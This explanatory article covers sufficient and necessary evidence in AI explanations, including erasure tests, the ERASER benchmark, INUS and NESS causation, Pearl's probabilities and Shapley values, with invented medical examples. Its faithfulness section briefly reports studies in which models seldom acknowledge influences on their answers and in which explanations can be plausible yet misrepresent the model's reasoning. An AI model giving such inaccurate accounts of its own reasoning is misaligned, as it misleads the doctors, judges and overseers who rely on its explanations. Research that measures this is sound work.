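# Sufficient and Necessary Evidence in AI Explanations

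## What makes evidence sufficient or necessary for an answer?

AI systems often show evidence for their outputs, such as a highlighted line in a patient's record, links to sources, or reasoning written out before a conclusion. In explainable AI, the field that tries to account for such outputs, evidence is sufficient if it alone would have been enough for the answer, and necessary if the answer would have changed without it. The terms come from logic, where a condition either is sufficient or isn't, but with AI models both properties usually come in degrees. Both can concern either the model or the person who reads its output.

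Evidence takes four main forms. Highlighted text, which researchers call a rationale, is a part of the input that a person or a model has marked as the grounds for an answer. A citation points to a source, such as a clinical guideline or a court decision. Retrieved passages come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a language model (a program that generates text) to base its answer on. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before its final answer.

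These forms overlap, since a cited source is often also a retrieved passage. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with supporting evidence. Of the 126 that use outside sources, 58% retrieve them before the model writes, while 18% look for them afterwards. A source found only after the answer is finished cannot have influenced that answer, even if it fits well.

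### Two invented cases

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads the record of a patient with chest pain and advises admission. Its confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer, is 0.90 on the full record. (The numbers in this case and the next are illustrative.) Confidence falls to 0.88 if someone deletes everything except the blood test, and to 0.87 if they delete only the blood test. Researchers call this kind of deletion experiment an erasure test.

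The sufficiency gap is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence on the evidence alone. A small gap means that the evidence is close to sufficient for the model's answer, and for the blood test the gap is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The removal drop is the confidence on the full input minus the confidence with the evidence removed. A large drop means that the evidence is necessary for the model's answer, but here the drop is only 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03. The blood test is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Presumably other entries in the record support the same answer, which makes the test redundant evidence.

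Suppose an assistant recommends a drug dose, and the right dose depends on both kidney function and body weight. Its confidence is 0.90 when it sees the full record. Kidney function is necessary because removing it lowers confidence to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. It is not sufficient because confidence is only 0.45 when the assistant sees kidney function alone, which leaves a gap of 0.45.

| Evidence | Full record | Evidence alone | Evidence removed | Sufficiency gap | Removal drop |
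|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test (admission) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Kidney function (dose) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the evidence for their answers, uses the same subtractions but calls the drop after removal "comprehensiveness". The two patterns also occur with passages in a model's prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes passages that are enough for a correct answer but can be removed without harm, because the remaining passages supply the same information. It also describes passages whose removal harms the answer but which are not enough to support it on their own.

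### How much the scores establish

A gap of 0.02 is impressive only if the model is much less confident with no record at all. If the assistant advises admission for almost everyone with chest pain, it might reach 0.86 on an empty record, and the blood test then adds very little. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found a real case of this among Wikipedia comments that annotators had checked for personal attacks. Their model was strongly biased towards predicting "no attack". The annotators had highlighted nothing in one harmless comment, and this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency (where 1 is best) and 0.0 for necessity.

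To correct the sufficiency measure, they use the empty input as a baseline and divide the confidence that the evidence adds by the confidence that the full input adds. If confidence on an empty record is 0.20, the blood test scores (0.88 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.97. If it is 0.86, the blood test scores (0.88 − 0.86) / (0.90 − 0.86), or 0.5. The sufficiency gap is 0.02 in both cases.

Deleting the rest of the record is also a fairly weak test of sufficiency. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a strict test, in which the answer must stay the same whatever else the input contains. The word "great" can be enough to signal a positive review, but it fails the strict test because "not great" is negative. In nine of the ten datasets they examined, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and opinionated text, some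 items were contained whole in other items with a different label. For a model that fits those labels, no method can select a strictly sufficient excerpt for every item. Some excerpt always passes the deletion test, because the entire input does. In the chest-pain case, 0.88 shows that the advice holds when the other entries are deleted. It does not show that the advice would hold if a new entry reported that the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples, and ideally it would not.

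Lower confidence doesn't necessarily change a model's answer. At a probability of 0.35, the original dose may still be the model's first choice if several other doses share the rest. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measure changes in the answer instead of confidence. They asked eight language models to match 100 synthetic clients, each described by 18 details such as age and assets, to one of 13 advisors. To score a detail for necessity, they replaced it with the most different value available and counted how often the recommendation changed over three trials. To score it for sufficiency, they kept it, masked the other 17 and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. The list of advisors remained in place throughout, so a detail tested "alone" was still accompanied by that list.

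The two scores often disagreed about which details mattered most. Pawar and colleagues compared them on the three details that the models named as most influential. The rank correlation between the necessity and sufficiency orders was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical orders. In a second task, rating how risky a user's prompt is, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. The disagreement in the invented cases is therefore fairly ordinary, though its size depends on the task.

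### Enough for the reader, or enough for the model

All of these scores concern the model. A doctor who reads the recommendation asks instead whether the blood test would justify *her* in concluding that the patient should be admitted. That depends on medicine and on what she already knows, and the model's probabilities do not settle it. Evidence is sufficient for a reader if she could justifiably reach the answer from it alone, and necessary if she could not do so from the remaining evidence.

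Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that favour an act from the reasons that moved someone to do it. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, such as reducing child obesity, but tax them because a few ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. Reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it doesn't explain why the government imposed it. The parallel is loose in one respect, because a motivating reason is something the agent takes to favour the act, whereas an erasure test only shows that an output changed.

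Carton and colleagues give an example of evidence that is sufficient for a reader but not for a model. One item in their data pairs a sentence about a man who sits on a couch with the claim that he is laying down on it, and the model has to judge how the two relate. The human annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Given only those words, the model scored 0.002 for sufficiency. Removing them lowered its confidence by 0.999, nearly all of it, so the words were necessary for the model but far from sufficient. Evidence can also be sufficient for a model but not for a reader. If the hospital assistant responds to the fact that somebody ordered a blood test, whatever the result, that entry could be sufficient for the model but of little use to the doctor.

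In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name two relations between a statement and a source. In a *corroborative* attribution, the source supports the statement because it contains the same words or a valid paraphrase, or because the statement follows from it. This relation does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same statement if a different model produced it.

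An attribution is *contributive* if the source affected the model's output. The formal definition covers training documents and compares the model with a counterpart trained without the document. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. On one version of the test, the document did not contribute if the counterpart answers "3,475,000 meters", because the original claim still follows from that, but it did contribute if the counterpart answers only "At least 3,000 kilometers". For material in the prompt, Worledge and colleagues suggest a simpler test that compares the model's outputs with and without that material.

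That simpler comparison is the relevant one for retrieved passages, and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds a method around it. The paper describes a model that misreads a fact in an article and generates a false statement. A search for corroboration, meaning text that supports the statement, may find nothing. A search for contribution, meaning text that led the model to generate the statement, finds the misread fact, which someone correcting the error needs. Trinh and colleagues describe the opposite situation. A passage of software documentation correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library, but the model may already have learned this in training. If so, removing the passage changes nothing and its contribution score falls close to zero, even though a reader would need that passage to check the answer.

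Depending on the task, a user may need sources that support an answer, sources that influenced it, or both. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract. She wants corroboration from local law, which need not have been in the training data. She may also want to know whether the draft takes its wording from contracts written for another state.

Corroboration and contribution differ in whether they concern the reader or the model, as well as in whether they test sufficiency or necessity. A source corroborates a statement if the statement follows from it, which makes the source sufficient for a reader. A source contributes to an output if the output would differ without it, which makes the source necessary for the model. Someone who confirms that a citation supports a claim, and then finds that deleting the source does not change the output, has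 tested sufficiency for the reader and necessity for the model. These checks do not show whether the reader could do without the source, or whether the source alone would have led the model to its answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define two related properties of an explanation as a whole. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

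Plausibility is also different from support. A hurried reader may be persuaded by a passage that doesn't support the claim, and a dense table of trial results may fail to persuade anyone even though it does. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and argues that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

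Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model works.

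The argument rules out judging by eye but leaves room for experiments on the model, such as erasure tests. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the assumption that different parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which they report without endorsing. The assumption fails in the dosing case, because what kidney function adds depends on whether the weight is present. The sufficiency gap and the removal drop are best read as partial measures of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for a graded notion of faithfulness because every explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a mismatch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions and this graded view, and adds that a check is worthless unless it could refute the explanation.

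Asking the model what it relied on is no substitute for such a check. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. Nine of them acknowledged the suggestion's influence in only 1–31% of the cases where it had affected their reply. One model, after training to acknowledge such influence in its written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 there but only 0.50, which is chance, in its final answer.

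## What happens when evidence is redundant or works only together?

Suppose the record of the patient with chest pain also contains a heart trace that points towards admission about as clearly as the blood test does. The assistant's confidence is 0.86 when it is given only the trace and 0.89 when only the trace is deleted. Like the blood test, the trace is sufficient for the assistant's answer but not necessary. Deleting both tests lowers the assistant's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30. A tester who deleted entries one at a time would miss this drop, find that neither test mattered much, and might conclude that the assistant had not used them.

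| Evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence removed | Sufficiency gap | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Heart trace | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The pair is therefore necessary even though neither member is necessary on its own. The drops for the individual members add up to only 0.04, which is 0.56 less than the drop for the pair.

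In the dosing case, adding up the drops from removing each item alone overstates the pair's contribution instead of understating it. The drop for kidney function was 0.55. Suppose that the drop for body weight is 0.45, and that removing both lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.30. The single drops add up to 1.00, but the pair's drop is only 0.60. Each item is of little use without the other, so removing either one destroys most of what the pair contributes, and the sum counts that loss twice. A tester can distinguish the two cases by also removing the items together, because the pair's drop is larger than the sum of the single drops when the items are redundant and smaller when they work only together.

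### Redundancy in real documents

Long documents often state a fact more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a report in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark that uses this report accepts only the page 7 chart as evidence. In a sample of 154 questions from that benchmark, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the accepted evidence. A small human check suggested the true share is nearer a third.

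One experiment tested how copies of a fact affect erasure tests by giving four models six pages at a time, always including a copy, and masking the accepted location of the fact. Between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When every known location was masked, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, a test that masked only the accepted location would find that location unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact. These percentages come from 25–32 answers per model, on questions chosen because they had copies, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

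The obvious remedy is to find the copies and mask them together. An automatic method for doing this closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking all the annotated ones. But it only looks for passages that establish the same fact with the same value, so it would not pair a blood test with a heart trace, which are different facts that support the same conclusion.

### INUS conditions and the NESS test

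Lawyers have long faced the same problem. Courts usually test for necessity by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes two fires that join and burn down a house, either of which would have been enough alone. Neither fire was necessary, so the test implies that neither caused the damage, a conclusion that courts reject. The entry describes such causes as individually sufficient but only jointly necessary, as the blood test and the trace are. Kidney function and weight are like ordinary cooperating causes, which are individually necessary but only jointly sufficient.

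One answer comes from the philosophy of causation. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit, inflammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and the short circuit was an indispensable part of that combination. It was not sufficient alone, and it was not necessary because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Formally, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example, A is the short circuit, P is the fire, X is the material and the missing sprinkler, and Y is every other way for the fire to start.

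Kidney function is an INUS condition of the recommended dose if the model could also have reached that dose by another route, such as a specialist's earlier prescription. The blood test is sufficient without a partner X, so it fits Mackie's looser label, "at least an INUS condition". But he adds that saying "A caused P" often implies that no other sufficient condition was present. The heart trace is another sufficient condition, so it violates that requirement. Mackie's basic account therefore works better for the short circuit than for the two fires.

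Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which drops the but-for requirement. An event is a cause if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without that event. Each fire passes, because a set can include one fire and leave out the other. The blood test and the trace pass in the same way, as do kidney function and weight. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test is a corollary of this wider test and works only when causes are not redundant. However, the NESS test gives only a yes-or-no answer and does not measure how much an item contributed. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combines the test with a condition that the cause must make a difference.

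The law also distinguishes two fires that burn down a house together from a fire that arrives after another has already destroyed it. In the second case, only the earlier fire is a cause. Deleting text cannot make this distinction, so it cannot show whether the assistant used both tests or relied on the blood test and used the trace only when the blood test was missing. Yuan and colleagues likewise note that if two regions state the same fact, masking either or both cannot reveal which one the model read.

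### Minimal sets and the duality between them

Minimal sufficient conditions reappear in research on classifiers that can be written out as logical rules. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of set for a given input and prediction:

- A minimal sufficient set is a group of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any member is dropped.
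- A minimal answer-changing set is a group of features whose values could be altered, with all the others fixed, so as to change the prediction. No smaller part of the group would do.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Under their theorem, the minimal answer-changing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa.

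In the chest-pain case, if the answer counts as "admit" whenever confidence is at least 0.5, and adding entries never undoes that advice, the minimal sufficient sets are {blood test} and {heart trace}. When the change is deletion, keeping either entry preserves the answer, so the only minimal answer-changing set is {blood test, heart trace}. Conversely, the smallest sets that overlap with this pair are {blood test} and {heart trace}, which are the minimal sufficient sets.

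| Case | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal answer-changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | {blood test}, {heart trace} | {blood test, heart trace} |
| Drug dose | {kidney function, weight} | {kidney function}, {weight} |
| Any two of three findings are enough | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Reading a short text | {short, new thread}, {short, known author} | {short}, {new thread, known author} |

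The last row adapts an example from the paper, in which a classifier predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "reads" for a short text that starts a new thread or has a known author, and this text is short, starts a new thread and has a known author. Length is necessary by itself because it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, while the thread and the author are redundant with each other. Ignatiev and colleagues list only {short, new thread} as sufficient here, but their rules make {short, known author} sufficient too. By the duality, if {short, new thread} were the only sufficient set, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, and it doesn't.

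*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states a further consequence as a separate result: a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal answer-changing set. A feature may therefore belong to both kinds of set even if removing it alone doesn't change the answer.

The proof assumes that fixing more features never cancels a guarantee. This is true by definition in the logical setting, but it may not hold in deletion tests on real models, where a new entry may reverse the advice. Confidences are also weaker than guarantees. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a first duality for a probabilistic version, in which changing a set of features only has to change the prediction with a probability above a chosen threshold.

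### Pearl's probabilities of causation

The logical sets describe a single input, while three probabilities defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl describe how often a cause is necessary or sufficient across many cases. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2000, sets them out for yes-or-no variables. Here, X = 1 means that a patient's blood test is abnormal, and Y = 1 means that the assistant advises admission. Y(1) is the advice that would follow if the test were abnormal, and Y(0) is the advice if it were normal.

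- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0)

Among patients with an abnormal test and advice to admit, PN is the share whose advice would have been different with a normal test. Among patients with a normal test and no advice to admit, PS is the share who would have received that advice with an abnormal test. PNS is the share of all patients who would receive advice to admit with an abnormal test but not with a normal one.

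In a hypothetical example, an assistant advises whether to admit 100 patients. It would advise admitting 40 whatever their test showed, 30 only if the test were abnormal, and 30 never. Half of each group has an abnormal test. Of the 35 patients with an abnormal test and advice to admit, 15 would not have received that advice if the test had been normal, so PN is 15/35, or 0.43. Of the 30 with a normal test and no advice to admit, an abnormal test would have changed the advice for 15, so PS is 0.50. PNS is 0.30, because the advice depends on the test for 30 of the 100 patients. If X = 1 means an abnormal test and Y = 1 means advice to admit, then PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS, which here gives 0.35 × 0.43 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.30. Redundancy lowers PN, because the 40 patients have other evidence for admission. PS is lower when the test works only with other evidence that is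 missing, which may be why 30 patients would never be admitted.

These quantities differ from deletion scores in three ways. First, setting the blood test to "normal" supplies evidence against admission, whereas deleting it leaves the result missing. Second, in Pearl's framework the change also affects whatever depends on it, so a doctor's note that mentions the abnormal result would change too, whereas deletion leaves the note in place. Third, PS starts with patients who lack both the evidence and the answer, and adds the evidence. The sufficiency gap starts with a record that already produced the answer, and removes everything except the evidence.

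Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. Tian and Pearl show that frequency data alone therefore cannot fix any of the three probabilities, though data can narrow their ranges. Exact values need assumptions, such as that the exposure never prevents the outcome and that no hidden factor influences both. Under these two assumptions, PN equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the outcome's frequency with the exposure divided by its frequency without it. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which corresponds to a PN above one half. An AI model is easier to study in this respect because a researcher can run it on two versions of the same record.

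### Searching for sets that are sufficient, necessary or both

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use simpler probabilities. For a condition c and an outcome y, sufficiency is P(y | c) and necessity is P(c | y), both calculated over a chosen collection of real or altered inputs. They compare these to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts y whenever c holds. Pearl's necessity instead corresponds, in their framework, to how sufficient the *absence* of c is for the *opposite* outcome.

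They also score a whole set of conditions, which counts as present if at least one member holds. Suppose 100 altered versions of the chest-pain record lead to admission, with the blood test intact in 70 of them and at least one of the two tests intact in 98. The blood test then scores 0.70 for necessity and the set scores 0.98. Redundant items therefore add to the set's coverage instead of cancelling each other out. However, a high necessity score alone does not show that a condition influences the decision, because any condition that holds for every record, such as having a date, scores 1.

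Their algorithm checks conditions from simplest to most complex, keeping each one that reaches a chosen level of sufficiency unless a simpler one already does. It then reports how much of the outcome the kept conditions cover together. In the chest-pain case, it would return the two tests as separate routes to admission. In one of their examples of joint evidence, a model wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as a positive review. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient together, and replacing any one of them reversed the prediction.

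The duality described above fails for another review, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". The word "choose" was enough for a negative prediction when placeholders replaced all the other words, but replacing only "even" made the prediction positive. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that testing every subset of an input's parts is often impractical. For spam emails, they reduced the text to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

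Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define sufficiency and necessity for numerical outputs. They keep a set S of features, fill in the rest from a reference distribution and average the model's predictions. S is sufficient within a tolerance ε if this average is within ε of the original prediction. S is necessary within ε if, when S is replaced and the other features are kept, the average is within ε of the baseline, which is the average prediction when all features are replaced. Necessity therefore requires more than a large drop when S is removed, since the prediction must return almost to the baseline.

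Under these definitions the whole input always passes both tests. Keeping all of it reproduces the original prediction, and replacing all of it gives the baseline, so both errors are zero. An explanation that highlights everything is useless, however, so Bharti and colleagues limit the number of features in S. Their unified version then looks for the set within that limit that minimises

α × (sufficiency error) + (1 − α) × (necessity error),

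where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on sufficiency.

This example assumes that deletion is the replacement, the assistant's baseline is 0.20, and α is 0.5. The blood test has a sufficiency error of 0.02 but a necessity error of 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67, for a combined score of 0.345. The pair's errors are 0.01 and 0.10, for a combined score of 0.055. With a limit of one item, the method selects the blood test, and with a limit of two, it selects the pair. A low combined score also guarantees that neither error is large. At α = 0.5, each error is at most twice the score, which is 0.11 for the pair.

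In a study of a model that detects bleeding in brain scans, the sufficient and necessary sets were visibly different. In the scans shown, the sufficient set covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, because one was enough for the model. The necessary set covered at least part of every haemorrhage, and the unified set was nearly identical to it. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could miss a bleed. However, masking necessary features may not change the model's answer. Masking all the haemorrhages in one scan lowered the prediction to about 0.64, the model's output for an average image, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the answer would still have been "haemorrhage".

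### What Shapley values do with redundant items

Many explanation tools give each item a single score, most often the Shapley value from game theory. This is how much an item raises the model's confidence when it joins a group of other items, averaged over every order in which the items could join. Watson and colleagues describe it as an item's average contribution to the sufficiency of a random group.

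Shapley values can be calculated for the two tests while the rest of the record stays in place. The blood test raises confidence from 0.30 to 0.89 if it is added first, and from 0.87 to 0.90 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.59 and 0.03, which is 0.31. The same calculation gives the trace 0.29, and the two values add up to the 0.60 drop from removing both tests. They are clearly better measures of the tests' contributions than the drops of 0.03 and 0.01 from removing each test alone. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which every AI agent in a team has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes little because its clone remains, but Shapley values give both clones equal credit.

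But the values don't show why an item earned its credit. In the dosing case, kidney function gets 0.35 and weight gets 0.25, which again add up to 0.60. These four numbers alone don't show that either test can be deleted safely but both dosing items are needed. Measuring the interaction separately provides that information. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares systems that fetch passages, reports such a measure next to Shapley values. It is positive when two retrievers are redundant and negative when together they provide information that neither provides alone.

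Splitting credit can also push a decisive fact down the ranking. If ten passages state it, each gets about a tenth of the credit, and a minor fact that appears once may rank above them all. Yuan and colleagues observed this with ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random deletions instead of computing Shapley values. With a copy present, the accepted passage received about a third of the score it received in cases without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received roughly the full score. *MaxShapley* (2025) presents a method for crediting sources in AI search that gives more credit to the more relevant source when sources overlap. Its scores measure how well each source supports the key points of an answer, not whether the source influenced the model.

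Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of items, which means 1,024 subsets for ten items and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also describes the simplifying assumption of independent documents as unrealistic, because documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap.

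## What do the erasure benchmarks measure, and what did they find?

Before sufficiency and necessity became test scores, researchers used them as goals for training. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together: a generator, which selects words from a text, and an encoder, which makes a prediction from those words alone. Training minimised

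(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The result should be a short rationale, made of phrases instead of scattered words, that is sufficient for the encoder. The networks learned from beer reviews and their ratings, and never saw a human rationale. Even so, 96% of the words that the best version selected for a beer's appearance came from sentences that people had labelled as describing appearance. The figure was 81% for words chosen by attention, the weights a network gives to words as it processes a text.

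Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that such a system can meet its goals without explaining anything. If the generator can already classify a review, it could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, and the encoder would learn this code. A single word would then be sufficient for the prediction, whatever the word was. Something like this happened in one of their trained systems, which gave ". looks", "no" and "no" as its rationale for a scathing review of a cloudy beer.

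To fix this, they required that the leftover words be poor predictors of the answer, a condition they called comprehensiveness. They trained a third network to predict the answer from the leftover words, and rewarded the generator when that network did badly. The rationale for the same review became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". When evidence is redundant, this condition pushes the generator to select every copy, because the third network could predict the answer from any copy left out.

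### How ERASER works

ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, turned these two conditions into scores for any method that highlights evidence. Yu and colleagues had trained a new network on the text without the highlighted evidence to test how much information remained. ERASER instead runs the existing model on that text without retraining, so it tests how that particular model responds.

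The benchmark combines seven datasets, with lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Dataset | Task | Average length | Do the human rationales mark all the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Judge whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | 4,761 | For some test items |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | For some test items |
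| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 774 | For all test items |
| FEVER | Judge whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | More or less |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer that depends on several sentences | 303 | More or less |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 28 | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 16 | More or less |

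The last column matters because people often stop marking evidence once they have marked enough. Their rationales should be sufficient for a reader, but they leave redundant evidence unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive marking of some long documents. Their entry for FEVER is debatable. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) shows a FEVER text in which two separate sentences each support the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One states the number, and the other says how the first three and the last one ended. Because either sentence is enough, Glockner and colleagues score a model's selection against the closest human rationale and do not require the model to find both.

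ERASER's first group of scores measures agreement with the human marks, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For highlighted passages, the benchmark divides the number of tokens that both the model and the person marked by the number that either marked, and counts a result above 0.5 as a match. If a model marks six tokens and a person marks eight, with five in common, the result is 5/9, or 0.56, so the passages match. For methods that give every token an importance score, AUPRC measures how well the scores rank human-marked tokens above the rest. People agreed fairly well with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

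ERASER measures faithfulness with the removal drop (named "comprehensiveness") and the sufficiency gap (named "sufficiency"). The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread because a *low* score is good. Either score can be negative. A negative removal drop means the model became more confident without the supposed evidence, which suggests that the evidence was not the reason for its answer.

Methods that rank tokens need a cut-off before anyone can delete "the rationale". ERASER offers two solutions. One is to take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. For the removal drop, the score is

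(1/6) × Σ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)], for k = 0 to 5,

where m is the model's confidence in its original answer, x is the full input, rₖ is the set of tokens deleted at step k, and step 0 deletes nothing. If the drops at the five later steps were 0.02, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31 and 0.55, for example, the score would be 1.12/6, or 0.187. A modest average may therefore include a large drop when half the text is gone.

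### What the early results showed

Systems like that of Lei and colleagues pass only the selected words to the network that predicts. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction, so they score only how well the selected words match human marks. This seems generous, since the one-word code described by Yu and colleagues would also count as faithful. On Movie Reviews, one such system, trained without human rationales, had an F1 score of 0.920 (1 is perfect) for classifying reviews but only 0.012 for matching human-marked passages.

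For methods that rank tokens, the benchmark reports each score next to that of a random ranking. The results below are for one model on Movie Reviews. "Gradient" ranks words by how much a tiny change in their numerical representation would affect the output. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

| Method | Agreement with human marks (AUPRC, high is good) | Removal drop (high is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) |
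|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with the human marks barely more than chance, but removing the words it picked affected the model most. Attention agreed best with people, but removing its words had a smaller effect. The two nearly tied on the sufficiency gap, so the reason to prefer LIME over attention on this dataset is its necessity result. Someone who judged the methods by how sensible their highlights looked would probably have chosen attention.

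LIME had both the largest removal drop and the smallest sufficiency gap on six of the seven datasets. On FEVER, attention did almost the same as random, with a removal drop of 0.037 compared with 0.034 for random, and a sufficiency gap of 0.122 for both. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency gap was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random. LIME has an advantage on these measures because it ranks parts of the input by altering them and measuring how the output changes, which is close to what the test does.

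These numbers are hard to interpret without the random row. Random words had a gap of 0.330 on Movie Reviews but −0.026 on Evidence Inference, where the model performed poorly. A gap of zero would therefore be excellent on the first dataset but worse than random words on the second. Random baselines also matter for recent models. *ICE* (2026) tested written reasoning from ten frontier models and reached a different conclusion from ERASER on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, mostly because deleting random tokens also produced high scores.

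### Why scores from different models are not comparable

The scores depend on a model's confidence as well as on which words it uses. Suppose two models rely on the same words, and removing them lowers one model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.20 and the other's from 0.60 to 0.20. Their removal drops are 0.75 and 0.40, but this difference doesn't measure the quality of the highlighted evidence.

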